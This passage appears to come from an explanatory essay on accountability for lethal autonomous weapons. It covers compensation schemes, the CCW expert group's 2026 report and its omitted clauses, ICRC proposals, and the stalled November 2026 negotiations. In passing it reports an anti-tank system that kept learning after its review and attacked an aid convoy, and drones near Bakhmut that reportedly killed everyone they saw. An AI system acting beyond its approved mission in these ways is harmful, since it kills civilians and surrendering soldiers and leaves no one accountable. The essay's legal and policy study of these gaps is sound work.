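| Nobody read the test report, and the drone destroyed an ambulance | The state probably pays | The state pays | The state pays |
| The drone passed thorough tests and failed unforeseeably | The state probably does not pay | The state pays | The state pays |
| The drone hit the right lorry and killed a passer-by, and the harm was not excessive | The state does not pay | The state does not pay | The state pays |

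The wider version avoids a perverse incentive in the narrower one. In the earlier invented example, soldiers honestly mistake civilians for fighters 15 times in 1,000 attacks, and machines do so 10 times. If the army must pay compensation only for the machines' errors, it saves money by sending soldiers, and more civilians come under attack. A rule that covers both kinds of error gives the army a reason to choose whichever makes fewer.

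A duty to compensate civilians for lawful, unintended harm also creates new difficulties. A country driving out an invader would owe compensation to the civilians it harmed, just as the invader would. An enemy that hides among civilians could increase the compensation its opponent owes, as well as endanger those civilians. A treaty could solve the first problem by making the aggressor pay for all the damage, as Iraq did after invading Kuwait, but somebody would have to decide who the aggressor was.

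Critics may also object that compensation puts a price on killing, since a rich state could treat a payment of $6,000 as a small fee for a risky strike. This is a good argument against low awards and against compensation as the only remedy. But criminal law would still apply to anyone who attacked civilians on purpose, and without war torts the state pays nothing for most of these deaths.

The most serious obstacle to strict liability is that states would have to agree to it. They have done so before, in the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under that convention and received 3 million. But wars harm civilians far more often than falling satellites do, so states would have to pay far more.

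The 2016 proposal treats an autonomous weapon system as an unusually dangerous weapon, while under the 2022 version how it is classified does not matter. Both would close the gap in compensation without identifying a culprit. A state could pay the family without ever explaining to them why the drone attacked.

### From the 2019 principle to the 2026 text

The negotiations in Geneva have focused on what people must do before and during an attack. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, including one against treating machines as persons. Another requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

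The principle treats the machine as a weapon, which rules out holding the machine responsible, but it does not establish who is. If no human had a guilty state of mind, the principle does not help a prosecutor prove one. It is also not binding.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) later tried to turn it into specific duties. Its December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), would have required states to ensure individual accountability and to investigate incidents that may involve violations. Under the draft, states should also train personnel to understand what a system can and cannot do in the conditions they expect, and give them interfaces they can understand. These duties resemble those in the American directive and the Political Declaration, where the training is also for people rather than the machine.

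To preserve human control, the draft recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. Users should be able to switch the system off in time, or it should be able to disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, "including through real-time machine learning". This rule might have stopped the anti-tank system that kept learning after its review from attacking the aid convoy. A separate clause called for a new review of significant modifications to how a system identifies targets. That clause could apply even if a state argued that the mission was still to destroy tanks and that only the system's way of recognising them had changed.

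The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the agreed elements include legal prohibitions, control and human judgement, measures against risk, and responsibility and accountability. Austria welcomed the agreement but said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

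The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the final report with a draft from June and found that the final version omits the clauses on new reviews, changes to a mission without human approval, and the number of attacks. It also omits a requirement that a system be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and a ban on using a system whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require.

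Israel argued against that ban, saying the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the draft without objection and only reflected existing law. If Austria was right, dropping it didn't change any state's obligations, but victims lost a clear text to cite when an army releases a weapon whose behaviour it cannot foresee.

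The loss of traceability may matter more. A representative of the University of Nottingham had defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Russia, India and Israel complained that such terms were unclear. But without such records, a family can seldom prove a breach, and a minister cannot explain the attack to the family.

States also disagreed over the word order of one phrase. Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", but the final report uses "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, and control as the power to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Supporters of the earlier wording, including Portugal, feared that putting "control" before "human" would allow a machine to exercise the control.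 Türkiye said it understood that neither word creates a legal standard beyond existing law or requires constant direct human control.

The report describes autonomous weapons fairly broadly. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the description covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. This answers Crootof's concern about networks in which no single part is an autonomous weapon. But the description may be too broad, since a distant sensor might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review merely because it could feed data into such an attack.

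According to the chair, a system is still covered if a person chooses the category of targets but the system picks the individual objects. This would include a drone that looks for any propane tank at a petrol station. The report therefore treats these systems as weapons throughout. It contributes most to closing the gap in active responsibility, because it sets out what officials and commanders should do before anyone is hurt.

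### Weapons that nobody can watch

Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the report a good start but argues that it leaves an enforcement gap for weapons that fly without contact with their operators. Its provisions on human control apply before and during deployment, but once the enemy jams a drone's radio link, only decisions made before launch can matter for liability. The operators have shown the software what a type of target looks like but not the specific object it will hit, and nobody can verify afterwards what the drone detected.

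These weapons fall within the report's definition, so the difficulty is proving responsibility for what they do. State responsibility can help because it attaches to the decision to launch. Investigators could also learn much from records that survive the crash, such as the software version, the target category and the boundaries of the mission. Requiring states to keep such records on the ground would solve part of the problem, but investigators would still lack evidence of what was in front of the camera.

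He proposes enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. The first proposal would work much like war torts if it included compensation. The second would apply to people who know the software better than any commander does. Under present law, a claim against a company can fail even when a court has power over the company and its assets. Relatives of the Vincennes's victims sued the American government and the makers of the Aegis system, and in 1992 an American appeal court dismissed the case because the claims arose from combat. Legislators would have to remove that protection. Company liability would treat the weapon as a defective product, so victims could receive compensation without having to identify a guilty programmer.

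### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants rules that make some deployments unlawful from the start. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes prohibiting any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or has a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

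Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object wherever it goes, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon. Earlier drafts included this restriction, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

Like the law on child soldiers, these rules would make the deployment itself unlawful. Launching the drones that reportedly killed everything they saw near Bakhmut would have been a breach, and nobody would have had to find out whether the dead soldiers were trying to surrender. This would make a breach much easier to prove when there is no video. The rules would also close the gap in criminal responsibility, but only if states made the prohibited use a crime. The drawback is that armies would have to give up anti-personnel systems even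 if some later proved better than soldiers at sparing people who surrender.

### The November 2026 conference

The ICRC and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked states to start negotiating a binding treaty at the convention's review conference in November. The number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the group's March session, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

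The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient and opposes new binding rules, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

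Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Early in the week, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

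States therefore have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. Both views are reasonable, because the parties have moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still veto any part of it.

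Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules must now pursue them outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, after talks within the convention had produced too little. Such a treaty could include the ICRC's prohibitions, and even strict liability, without Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the states that joined, and they could later leave. In 2025, five countries bordering Russia decided to withdraw from the mine ban.
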